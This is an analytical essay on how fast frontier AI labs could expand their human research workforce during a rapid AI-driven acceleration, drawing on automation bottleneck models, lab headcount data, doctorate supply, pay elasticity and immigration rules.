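# How fast frontier AI labs could grow their research workforce during a rapid AI acceleration

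## What does it mean for human researchers to hold back AI research?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Together they employ thousands of researchers to make each new model better than the last. A lab can do this in two ways, according to *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a study from the research group Forethought. It can use more computing power or write better software, which here includes the model's design, the training method, the choice of data and the tools around the finished system.

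Work on software repeats a cycle of steps. A researcher chooses a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone writes the code to test the idea and runs the experiment, usually on a small model because a full-size one costs too much. Someone then interprets the results, and senior staff decide which of many findings go into the next large model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts that the company's staff did every step by hand between 2021 and 2023, then began pasting in short pieces of code from chatbots, and now delegate hours of work at a time to AI agents that write and run code themselves. They have delegated much less of the work of choosing questions and deciding what goes into the model.

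### Why the last tasks set the pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of labour, and AI can do 90 of them. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes ten hours. Research therefore goes at most ten times faster, however good AI becomes at the part it already does. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. In this sense, people can hold back AI research even while doing their jobs perfectly well, because their part of the work now takes the most time.

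The quantity that matters is the human-only task share, meaning the fraction of AI research work, weighted by labour time, that AI cannot yet do. Call it h, and suppose AI does the rest a times faster than people did. The overall speed-up is then

1 / (h + (1 − h)/a).

If h is 10%, the overall speedup approaches 10x as a grows without limit. If AI is only ten times faster at its share of the work, the overall speedup is about 5.3x.

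Extra people enter through h. Imagine that a lab doubles the number of researchers on the human tasks and that this halves the time those tasks take, which is the most favourable case. Where AI's share is instant, the speed-up goes from 10 to 20. Where AI is ten times faster at its share, the speed-up goes from 5.3 to about 7.1, because part of the delay now lies with the machines. Hiring therefore pays best where people are the only thing left to wait for. (A formal model with a fixed stock of researchers treats this more carefully.)

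The simple case rests on three assumptions. The first is that all staff can do the remaining work. The tenfold gain requires people who spent a tenth of their week on human-only tasks to spend the whole week on them, but a good programmer may be a poor judge of which experiments are worth running. The second is that labs keep doing research the same way. A lab with nearly free coding might make up for a shortage of judgement by running a hundred mediocre experiments instead of five well-chosen ones. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution (σ). When σ is near 0, the scarcer input limits the pace of research, and at higher values an abundant input can stand in for it. The third assumption is that h stays at 10%, when in fact it falls as AI improves, possibly within the time it takes to recruit someone.

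### Software intelligence explosions and fixed labour

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by better software, with chips and human labour held fixed. Eth and Davidson start from the point when AI systems can do every research task at a lab. The lab can then run far more copies of these systems than it ever had leading researchers. The copies improve the software, which makes the next copies more capable and cheaper to run, so they find further improvements sooner. Diminishing returns slow this process, because the easy ideas come first and each new one takes more effort.

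*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for progress to accelerate by itself. A 1% rise in the efficiency of a lab's algorithms directly changes the rate of new improvements by x%, because researchers have more to build on but fewer easy ideas left. It also raises the capability of the lab's AI by y%, and each 1% of extra capability raises the rate of new improvements by z%. Progress accelerates by itself if x + yz is greater than 1. The human bottleneck limits z. If AI agents can help with only some parts of research because they lack what researchers call taste, further gains in their capability speed up improvements less and less.

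In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the loop was below the threshold. To reach it, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated that the increase had been around 9% per point since coding agents arrived, and thought it was rising.

Models of this kind hold human labour fixed to isolate the cause of faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that needs no growth in outside inputs, including human labour and training compute. If staff grew in the model, nobody could tell whether faster progress came from the feedback loop or from hiring. The assumption doesn't show what labs can do in practice. Eth and Davidson also hold hardware fixed, but point out that it would probably keep growing in reality.

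The same literature treats human labour as growing when it explains past progress. Eth and Davidson use the growing number of human researchers to measure how much effort earlier progress required. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, likewise credits steady hiring and growth in computing power with sustaining progress as ideas became harder to find. Cotra then claims that the human workforce is now "stuck growing at more or less the old rate", and that Anthropic probably could not have matched AI's recent contribution by hiring any number of people. This may well be right, but it is an empirical claim about labour markets and organisations that the growth models do not test.

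### How long the fast scenarios last

In a fast takeoff, AI goes from speeding up AI research to far exceeding human ability within months to about a year. Published scenarios differ in how long this takes and, more problematically, in what counts as the start.

Eth and Davidson think the first systems able to fully automate AI research could produce dramatically more advanced AI "within months", even on the same chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe years of advances happening in months or less. Their worked figure is slower than that phrase suggests. If the returns to research effort stayed at the levels historical data imply, and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about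 five weeks.

Cotra extrapolates from November 2026, before full automation, and reaches superintelligence within a year. The article itself calls this extrapolation naive. It is based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at 1.3 to 3 times and notes that a doubling is several months ahead of AI 2027, the best-known fast takeoff scenario. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

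How much hiring can help depends heavily on the starting point. After full automation, no tasks require humans, so extra researchers relieve no bottleneck. Recruitment can help only before that, while AI does most of the work and people do the rest. None of these sources provides a good measure of how long that period would last. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, which would leave more than a year.

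Three, six and twelve months are reasonable periods over which to test hiring. Three months is roughly the length of one large training run, so a lab that needed longer to recruit and prepare people would miss at least one model. Twelve months is the upper limit for a fast takeoff in Cotra's extrapolation, and six is a middle case for scenarios described only as taking "months". A slower transition would give recruiters more time and make the question less pressing.

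### Where automation stood in late 2026

The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates each task's human duration to a model's chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours.

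If that trend continued, 27 hours would become about 48 after three months, 86 after six and 270 after twelve, which is nearly seven working weeks. If a lab hires someone for tasks that take a person two weeks, AI may be able to do a good part of that work by the time the new hire is useful.

The tasks are tidier than real research, though. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people METR timed knew no more about the setting than a new hire would. METR's November update included some work that depends on judgement, and the models did worse on it. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training by trial and error works well where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply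 to work like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to appear.

The labs' own figures also show that people are still involved in the work. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from October, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code. Google saw no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's November finding that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March.

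None of these numbers measures the human-only task share. A change to which a researcher contributed one sentence of guidance counts toward the 88% as much as one that took the researcher all day. If people really did 88% of the labour, the simple formula would cap the speed-up at about 1.14, which is hard to reconcile with what METR found at Anthropic. The labs' own accounts also change quickly. In a late November interview, covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than an internal index, but this one is newer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will limit the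 speed-up.

### From a job offer to faster progress

Whether hiring could ease the bottleneck involves three separate questions, and it is easy to mistake a confident answer to one for an answer to all three.

Whether a lab can add staff depends on candidates, money, notice periods and visas. The labs' recent headcounts are relevant evidence, but total headcount is a poor guide by itself. The research workforce includes only people who do or direct AI research, while total headcount also includes salespeople, lawyers and many others.

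Adding staff may add little research input, which is the useful research work done in a period after allowing for skill, training time and duplicated effort. A lab could double its research workforce in a quarter and gain little input, or even lose some for a while, if experienced researchers stopped work to train the newcomers. Cotra makes the related point that a tenfold speed-up from AI, which is like each researcher living through ten days for every one outside, is worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people working together produce less than ten times what one would alone.

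How much that input speeds progress depends partly on experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, because adding researchers does not add chips. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of software discovery rises with the square root of labour. On that assumption, doubling a lab's research input with the same chips would speed up discovery by about 40%. Cotra estimates that doubling Anthropic's overall progress required an initial fourfold to ninefold boost to labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the same links and takes Anthropic's doubling as evidence against the strictest views of the compute bottleneck, but expects that a shortage of compute could still slow progress later.

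The answers can also differ for one lab and for the world. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic adds to Anthropic's research input and subtracts from OpenAI's. The world's total grows only if that person does better work in the new job, or if OpenAI fills the vacancy with someone from outside the field.

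## How fast have the labs grown so far?

Cotra argues that the human workforce can grow only about as fast as it did before. That rate was already high. Total staff at the leading labs has more than doubled every year since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and at that pace a lab grows by about a quarter every three months. It is much less clear how many of the new employees were researchers, and the research workforce has probably grown more slowly than the total.

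### Headcounts from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has the firmest numbers, because a US company must publish detailed information about itself before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic began that process with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Its staff therefore grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, doubling every 8.4 months on average.

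The labs were growing fast before that too. Pasricha reported in late 2023 in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from the news site The Information, that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 since the start of the year. OpenAI had grown from 375 in February to 770, and Cohere, a smaller developer of language models, from 150 in January to 275. Pasricha connected the hiring with the money these companies had raised, but the amount raised explains little of the difference in their growth rates. Cohere nearly doubled after raising $435 million in total, while OpenAI had raised $11 billion and grew only slightly faster.

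After 2023, the public headcounts for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are mostly estimates, many from market-research firms. In autumn 2025, these estimates were about 7,400 people for OpenAI and 6,700 for Google DeepMind. Meta's AI division, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek each had too few estimates to show a trend, and the latest figure for each was lower than those for the three larger labs.

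| Lab | Date | Total staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | about 940 | Company filing, in EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | Autumn 2025 | about 2,300 | Mostly market-research estimates |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | Company filing, in EconoTimes |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Pasricha |
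| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | Pasricha |
| OpenAI | Autumn 2025 | about 7,400 (probably too high) | Mostly market-research estimates |
| Google DeepMind | Autumn 2025 | about 6,700 | Market-research estimates and media reports |

The figure of 7,400 for OpenAI is doubtful. The trend in headcounts reported by the media at the time would not have reached that number until 2027, and Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned against the higher estimates. Market-research firms do not fully explain their methods, which can include collecting LinkedIn profiles and surveying companies. These methods may count contractors, or former employees who have not updated their profiles. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, instead uses company statements and press reports and aims to count full-time, permanent staff. It warns that even these counts may not be consistent across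 companies.

Some estimates also give only a year, and the choice of month can change the fitted growth rate by as much as 0.4, for example from 2.0 times a year to 2.4. For OpenAI, the media counts implied growth of about 1.7 times a year and the market-research counts about 2.0. For Anthropic, the media counts implied about 3 times a year and the market-research counts 2.4. The market-research figures therefore don't consistently overstate growth, even where they overstate headcount.

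Google DeepMind grew by about 1.4 times a year on these estimates, much more slowly than the other two labs, but the comparison is poor. Epoch AI points out that many OpenAI employees work in support roles whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Google also merged its two main AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, in 2023. A merger like this enlarges the AI division without adding researchers to the company.

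### Growth over three, six and twelve months

Economists who model AI progress usually give growth rates in log points. The growth in log points is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new level and the old one, so a workforce that doubles has grown by ln 2, or about 0.69 log points. The advantage is that log points add up over time. A lab that grows by 0.86 log points in a year at a steady pace grows by a quarter of that, 0.215, in three months. If a lab starts with N people and grows at g log points a year, then after t years it has

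N × e^(gt).

The figure of 0.86 log points a year comes from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which estimates how plausible a software intelligence explosion is. Tadepalli based it on two earlier estimates. Ho and Whitfill (2025) found that OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year (0.85 log points). Davidson et al. (2026) used Epoch AI's data to estimate that headcount at the AI labs had grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT's release (a factor of 2.4, or 0.88 log points). Tadepalli used 0.86 as a baseline, with a range of 0.64 to 1.15.

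| Rate of growth | Log points a year | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 estimates | 0.34 | 1.09× | 1.18× | 1.4× | 25 months |
| Tadepalli, low end | 0.64 | 1.17× | 1.38× | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Tadepalli, baseline | 0.86 | 1.24× | 1.54× | 2.4× | 9.7 months |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 to September 2026 | 0.99 | 1.28× | 1.64× | 2.7× | 8.4 months |
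| Tadepalli, high end | 1.15 | 1.33× | 1.78× | 3.2× | 7.2 months |

At the baseline rate, a lab would have 24% more people after three months, 54% more after six and 2.4 times as many after a year. The first quarter's growth is below 34%, a quarter of the yearly 136%, because in steady exponential growth most of the new people arrive late in the year.

The labs' combined growth estimate is more useful for judging how much AI research the world gained, because moves between labs cancel out. Combined growth of 140% a year has to come mostly from people outside the labs. That doesn't mean the world gained that much AI research, because some of those people were presumably already doing AI research at universities or other companies, and many of the rest were not researchers.

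### How many of the new staff were researchers?

Public headcounts cover whole companies, and the labs have become large commercial businesses over the same period. The best public evidence on the mix of staff is indirect and comes from job postings. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) classified the open roles on the labs' hiring pages in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The largest category at both was go-to-market (sales and related work), whose share had risen over the previous year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. The share of jobs helping customers use AI rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

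OpenAI had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3% of its listed roles. That implies about 700 listings in total, and so about 50 for research. But one listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none, so 50 listings could mean a small intake or several hundred people.

Job postings have other weaknesses as a guide to current staff. They show whom a company wants to hire, so a team with 20 openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet. Jobs that are hard to fill stay listed for longer, so postings would overstate research's share of staff if researchers are hard to find. Labs may also recruit well-known researchers without advertising, which would have the opposite effect. Some jobs are also hard to classify. Anthropic was advertising for teams that build the simulated settings in which models learn by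 trial and error, which could reasonably count as research or engineering. The 12% probably understates the share of openings that contribute to AI research.

Even so, the research workforce could have grown much more slowly than total staff. Suppose that 40% of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 did research, which is an assumption and not a reported figure, and that 12% of the roughly 4,360 people it added by September 2026 did. The research workforce would have grown from about 380 to about 900, or 2.4 times in 21 months, while the whole company grew 5.6 times. That is growth of about 1.6 times a year instead of 2.7, and about 13% over three months instead of 28%. If researchers were 30% of the staff at the start, their number would have grown about 1.8 times a year, and if they were half, about 1.5 times.

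This calculation probably understates research hiring, because it applies the mix of openings in March 2026 to the whole period, and sales made up a smaller share of openings a year earlier. Growth of 1.6 times a year is therefore a cautious estimate. The figure would be 2.7 if the research share had never fallen, and the true rate is likely between the two. There is also some direct evidence that technical hiring continued. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's study of its own workforce, says that the number of technical jobs was still rising. The study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that a smaller share of technical hiring was for junior positions. However, "technical" covers much more than research, so neither finding gives a research headcount.

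Total headcount is a misleading guide to the number of research staff, in different ways at different labs. Denain and Hutcheson note that Google's existing sales organisation handles distribution for Google DeepMind, so the division can sell more without hiring many salespeople. Its headcount may therefore track research staff more closely than OpenAI's does. xAI had 27 openings for people to label and produce training data, work that other labs tend to outsource or advertise less openly, so its headcount would include workers whom a rival's might leave out.

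The difference also affects estimates of whether progress could accelerate by itself. One of Tadepalli's two conditions compares the growth of AI efficiency (useful work per unit of computing power) with the growth of research labour. If efficiency grows faster than the labour that produced it, each round of research yields more than enough progress to sustain the next. In the baseline, efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year and labour by 0.86, a ratio of 1.07, which is just above the threshold of 1. The labour figure may be too high because it is based on total staff. Labour growth of 0.64 would raise the ratio to 1.44, and growth of 1.15 would lower it to 0.80. If the cautious estimate for Anthropic, about 0.5, held across the industry, the ratio would be about 1.8. If researcher numbers have grown more slowly, each researcher has produced more of the past progress, so an acceleration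 without extra people looks more likely. The growth of research labour is the model's largest source of uncertainty after the rate of efficiency progress.

### Is growth slowing as the labs get larger?

One would expect a lab's growth rate to fall as it gets larger, because a company of 5,000 has to hire 5,000 people to double, while a company of 100 needs only 100. Google DeepMind fits this expectation, as it was the oldest of the three labs and grew the slowest. OpenAI also seems to have slowed, from doubling within ten months in 2023 to growing by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 a year by 2025. The evidence for OpenAI's slowdown is weak, because the figures for the two periods come from different kinds of count.

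Anthropic's record is less clear. Its staff grew about 3.5 times during 2023 and about 3.1 times during 2024, then at an average of 2.7 times a year up to September 2026. On those figures alone, growth slowed a little as the company became much larger. But 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic tripled in size over the past year. If so, it had about 1,770 people in September 2025, and growth had slowed to about 2.3 times a year in the preceding nine months before speeding up again. If it instead had 2,300 people in autumn 2025, as a market-research estimate suggests, growth was about 3.3 times a year before then and 2.3 afterward. The tripling deserves more weight because Anthropic's study drew on its own employment records. On that evidence, a lab can reach several thousand employees without its percentage growth slowing.

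Money does not seem to have limited hiring. Anthropic's personnel costs for the first half of 2026 were $3.15 billion, nearly six times those of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. They rose much faster than headcount, and most of the increase was in company shares given to employees. Computing and infrastructure still cost almost three times as much as personnel. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that the company held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and that its revenue per employee was slightly below that of the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic has also committed to $637 billion of computing, so not all of this cash is available for hiring. The company could still have paid for a much larger staff, which suggests that something else set the pace of hiring, such as the supply of suitable candidates,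 the time needed to absorb them (a company that triples in a year has at least two newcomers for every veteran) or a judgement that it did not need more people.

A crash programme would require hiring on a scale that no lab in these figures has come close to. If Anthropic tripled its staff in the year to September 2026, it added a net average of about 290 people a month. To double its total staff in six months, it would have to add about 880 a month, three times as many, and to double in three months, about 1,770. Anthropic came close to the six-month pace in percentage terms in 2023, but it needed to add only 215 people to do so.

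Doubling the research workforce alone would require fewer hires than doubling the whole company. If Anthropic has about 900 researchers, as in the cautious estimate above, it could add another 900 in roughly three months at its recent rate of hiring, provided that it hired nobody else. If researchers still make up 40% of the company, it has about 2,100, and doubling that number would take about seven months. The calculation assumes that enough qualified people would accept, and recruiters who now fill sales jobs could not simply switch to finding researchers. Even so, a lab could grow its research workforce considerably faster than in the past without processing more new employees each month than Anthropic already does.

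## How many people could do this research, and how quickly could there be more?

Whether a lab could fill that many research jobs depends on how many people can do the work. A few thousand people have helped to develop frontier models, tens of thousands publish machine-learning research, and far more have a degree in computing or a related subject. Which of these groups is relevant depends on the tasks that AI leaves to people.

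### Counting the people

By the headcounts above, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have about 19,000 employees between them. The two guesses for Anthropic imply that researchers make up between 17% and 40% of its staff. If the same range holds for all three labs, they have roughly 3,300 to 7,800 researchers. Many of these researchers have presumably never made an important decision about a large training run.

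Conferences give a wider count. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS reports that the 2025 conference used 21,921 technical reviewers. Conferences mostly recruit reviewers from people who have published in the field, so the number of reviewers is a fair proxy for the number of active researchers, though it includes students with one or two papers and misses people at labs that publish little.

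The widest count of researchers, in *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), covers everyone who posted computer science papers to the preprint server arXiv. It rose from about 155,600 people in 2021 to about 308,600 in 2025, or roughly 19% a year. The labs' combined headcount grew by about 140% a year over much of the same period. Even if their research staff grew only half as fast, the labs were employing a growing share of the field's researchers.

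Most of those 308,600 people are not candidates for a frontier lab. Computer science includes databases, robotics and many other fields, and co-authoring one paper with four other people is enough to be counted. Two-thirds of the 2025 authors had posted no computer science paper there before 2022, and more than half of the 2021 authors posted none in 2025. The 68,081 people who posted in both years are a better estimate of how many have made a career of computer science research.

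New doctorates add much less than one might expect from these totals. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* counted 2,198 computing doctorates awarded in 2024–25 by the 109 US and Canadian departments that reported degrees. Inside Higher Ed, citing an earlier edition, reported that 28% of new computing doctorates specialised in AI or machine learning. At that share, roughly 600 of the latest graduates would be AI specialists, though the share may have risen since. About 62% of all graduates with a known first job went into industry. If the same proportion applied to AI specialists, fewer than 400 a year would join all North American companies combined. Anthropic alone has recently added about 290 employees a month across all roles.

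A lab could also recruit from physics, mathematics, quantitative finance and ordinary software work, which are large fields. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer, 2001) reports that US universities were already awarding about 19,000 doctorates a year in natural sciences and engineering in 1995. *The Effects of Scientists and Engineers on Productivity and Earnings* (Barth, Davis and colleagues) found that most scientists and engineers in industry do no research and development. SSTI's *Regardless of their jobs, scientists and engineers increase employers' productivity* puts the share of trained people outside research jobs at about 80%. Degree totals show how many people have mathematical or technical training, but not how many could design a useful machine-learning experiment.

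| Group | Size | Date | Source | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 3,300–7,800 | 2025–26 | Estimate from headcounts | Former staff and other labs |
| NeurIPS technical reviewers | 21,921 | 2025 | NeurIPS | People who publish elsewhere or not at all |
| Computer science authors active in both 2021 and 2025 | 68,081 | 2025 | Li and colleagues | Recent entrants and unpublished industry work |
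| All active computer science authors | about 308,600 | 2025 | Li and colleagues | Unpublished industry work |
| New computing doctorates, US and Canada | 2,198 a year | 2024–25 | Computing Research Association | Other countries and subjects |
| New science and engineering doctorates, US | about 19,000 a year | 1995 | Romer | Three decades of later change |
| New computing bachelor's degrees, US and Canada | 45,932 a year | 2024–25 | Computing Research Association | Self-taught programmers |

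There appear to be enough researchers for one lab to double its research workforce. If Anthropic has between 900 and 2,100 researchers, doubling them would take the equivalent of 4% to 10% of the NeurIPS reviewers. If all three labs tried to double at once, they would need the equivalent of 15% to 35%, and some of those reviewers already work for them. The labs would therefore have to hire away a large part of the machine-learning staff at universities and smaller companies, or hire less experienced people.

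### What higher pay does in the short run

Economists describe how supply responds to pay with the elasticity of supply, the percentage rise in the number of workers for each 1% rise in pay. Romer starts with an identity. If E is spending on research staff, N is their number and w is average pay, then

E = N × w.

A larger budget can go toward hiring more researchers or paying the same ones more. If the total number of researchers is fixed, all the extra money goes into pay. One company can still expand by outbidding another, but companies cannot all expand this way at once.

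If the elasticity of researcher supply is ε, the number of researchers N grows in proportion to w^ε, where w is pay, and therefore to E^(ε/(1+ε)), where E is total spending on pay. If ε is 1, the industry must double pay to double its researchers, which quadruples its spending. If ε is 0.5, it must quadruple pay and spend eight times as much. These elasticities are illustrative, and no real market follows such a formula over so large a change, but they show why a rich industry can raise its spending greatly and get few extra people.

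Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this by comparing changes in US federal research spending over time with the pay of scientific staff in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey. Between 1980 and 1984, a defence build-up raised federal research spending by 11% as a share of national income. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimate that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such rise, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a journalist's account of the study. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

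The study relies on only a few large budget changes, and a rise in pay does not prove that nobody new entered the field. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30% to 50% too high because they count higher pay as more research. If so, much of the money still bought research.

Recent pay data suggest that the shortage of AI researchers is limited to a narrow group. Anthropic's personnel costs have risen much faster than its headcount. But VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* reports that employers expected to pay new computer science PhDs less in 2026, after a 9.2% fall the year before. The survey covered 150 organisations of many kinds and may not have included any frontier labs. Still, if labs were desperate for any competent new graduate, other employers would probably have to offer more to compete.

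### Why training takes too long

Romer argues that even a lasting rise in pay may not produce many more scientists. Universities have fixed numbers of staff in each department and can respond to a rush of science students by making the courses harder. Students also know little about what they would earn. When Romer's assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, none supplied the distribution of their graduates' salaries, while seven of ten business schools did so at once.

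The number of US doctorates in natural sciences and engineering rose by about half between 1986 and 1995, from 12,500 a year to 19,000. Non-citizens accounted for most of the increase. Their number doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000, while the number of citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000.

The best-known test of a sudden increase in research money is the doubling of the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* (Ginther and Rosenbloom, 2025) describes how funding rose from $9.8 billion to $19.6 billion between 1998 and 2004. The number of new life-science doctorates stayed near 8,500 a year throughout that period, then began to rise in 2005 and reached about 12,000 by 2012. Students needed five or six years to finish, so most of those the money attracted graduated as the expansion ended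 or later. By then there were too few permanent jobs, and the share of new doctorates without a definite position rose from 27.6% in 1998 to 37% in 2012.

As Ginther and Rosenbloom point out, this was an uncontrolled experiment, so other causes may have contributed to the later rise. They also cite an estimate that a 10% increase in public support for graduate training raises the number of doctorates by 8% to 9%, so supply can respond strongly if there is money for training and employers can wait. Computing has the same lag. In a fixed group of departments that the Computing Research Association followed, computer science doctorates rose by 51% in five years, reflecting the large intakes of 2020 to 2022. New enrolments in those departments fell by 15% in 2025, so the number of graduates may soon peak.

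A lab that needed researchers quickly could hire some of the best doctoral students two or three years before they graduate. The departments in the survey had about 19,000 doctoral students in computing, and 2,400 students passed their qualifying exams in 2025. Hiring early would give the lab more people within months but leave fewer trained researchers and university teachers later. In a fast takeoff, the lab might consider that loss small, since the later researchers would arrive after the period that mattered.

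### Immigration and researchers in China

During the NIH expansion, laboratories filled their first new posts with researchers from abroad, who could arrive before the new doctoral students graduated. AI labs also depend on foreign talent. According to the Computing Research Association, nonresident students earned half of the computer science doctorates in 2025. Among new computing PhDs from US universities, about 93% of those whose location was known took their first job in the US.

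US universities can hire foreign researchers without a cap on visas, as Ginther and Rosenbloom note, but Congress caps the H-1B, the main work visa for company employees, at 85,000 new visas a year. Employers enter candidates in a lottery in March, and the winners can start in October at the earliest. Someone abroad who gets an offer in May and needs a new H-1B has missed that year's lottery and would wait about 17 months to start, longer than a fast takeoff would last.

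Labs have quicker options for many candidates. The O-1 visa, for people with an exceptional record, has no annual cap. For an extra fee, the immigration service promises to act on a petition within 15 working days, though a candidate abroad must then get a visa from a consulate. Foreign graduates of US universities can usually work for a time on their student visas, and people who already hold an H-1B can change employer without re-entering the lottery. A lab can also employ someone at an office outside the US. Immigration rules therefore matter most for talented people abroad who don't yet have much of a record. A lab would need to hire these people if it had already tried to recruit everyone well known.

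The rules also affect the next generation of researchers. Fewer new students enrolled in 2025 than the year before, even though foreign applications to the survey's fixed group of departments rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025. In the survey's conclusion, the Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes of a 26% drop in total master's enrolment in computer science.

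Many of the world's AI researchers are in China. By January 2025, China was producing more AI-relevant doctorates than the US, and its output was growing faster, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), although the US still produced a larger share of the top researchers. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 authors from China and 9,058 from the US, mostly on accepted papers. These figures probably count a person once for each paper, since one author appears 25 times. They also seem to be based on where an author's institution is, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford would count toward the US.

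American labs can hire from this pool only if researchers are willing and able to move, while Chinese labs can hire them locally without waiting for visas. The world's research workforce could therefore grow through Chinese labs even while American labs struggled to recruit.

### Could labs convert people from other fields?

The evidence from the NIH and the defence build-up may understate how quickly the AI research workforce could grow. Becoming a biologist takes years of training, but a physicist who already programs and understands statistics might learn enough machine learning in months. Google ran a year-long residency for this purpose, and OpenAI ran a six-month one. If such retraining works well, the number of AI researchers can grow by drawing people away from other fields, even if the total number of scientists stays the same.

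Publication records show that people change fields. Li and colleagues found that about three-quarters of those who posted their first computer science paper to arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. The largest group had published in computer science before and were new only to arXiv. But the number who had published only in other subjects grew about three times as fast as this group, as did the number with no visible publications. Most of those from other subjects came from the life sciences, medicine or engineering, and many may have been applying AI to problems in their own fields rather than improving it.

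Existing programmes are small compared with the labs' needs. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, has supported several hundred people since 2021. A lab could pay for a programme ten times as large, but it would have to find mentors, and the obvious candidates are researchers whose time is already scarce. Mentoring does seem to matter. Li and colleagues report that first-time authors in computer science were 19 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years if they had an established co-author than if their team was made up entirely of newcomers. Established researchers may choose more promising newcomers, though, so this doesn't prove that mentoring caused the difference.

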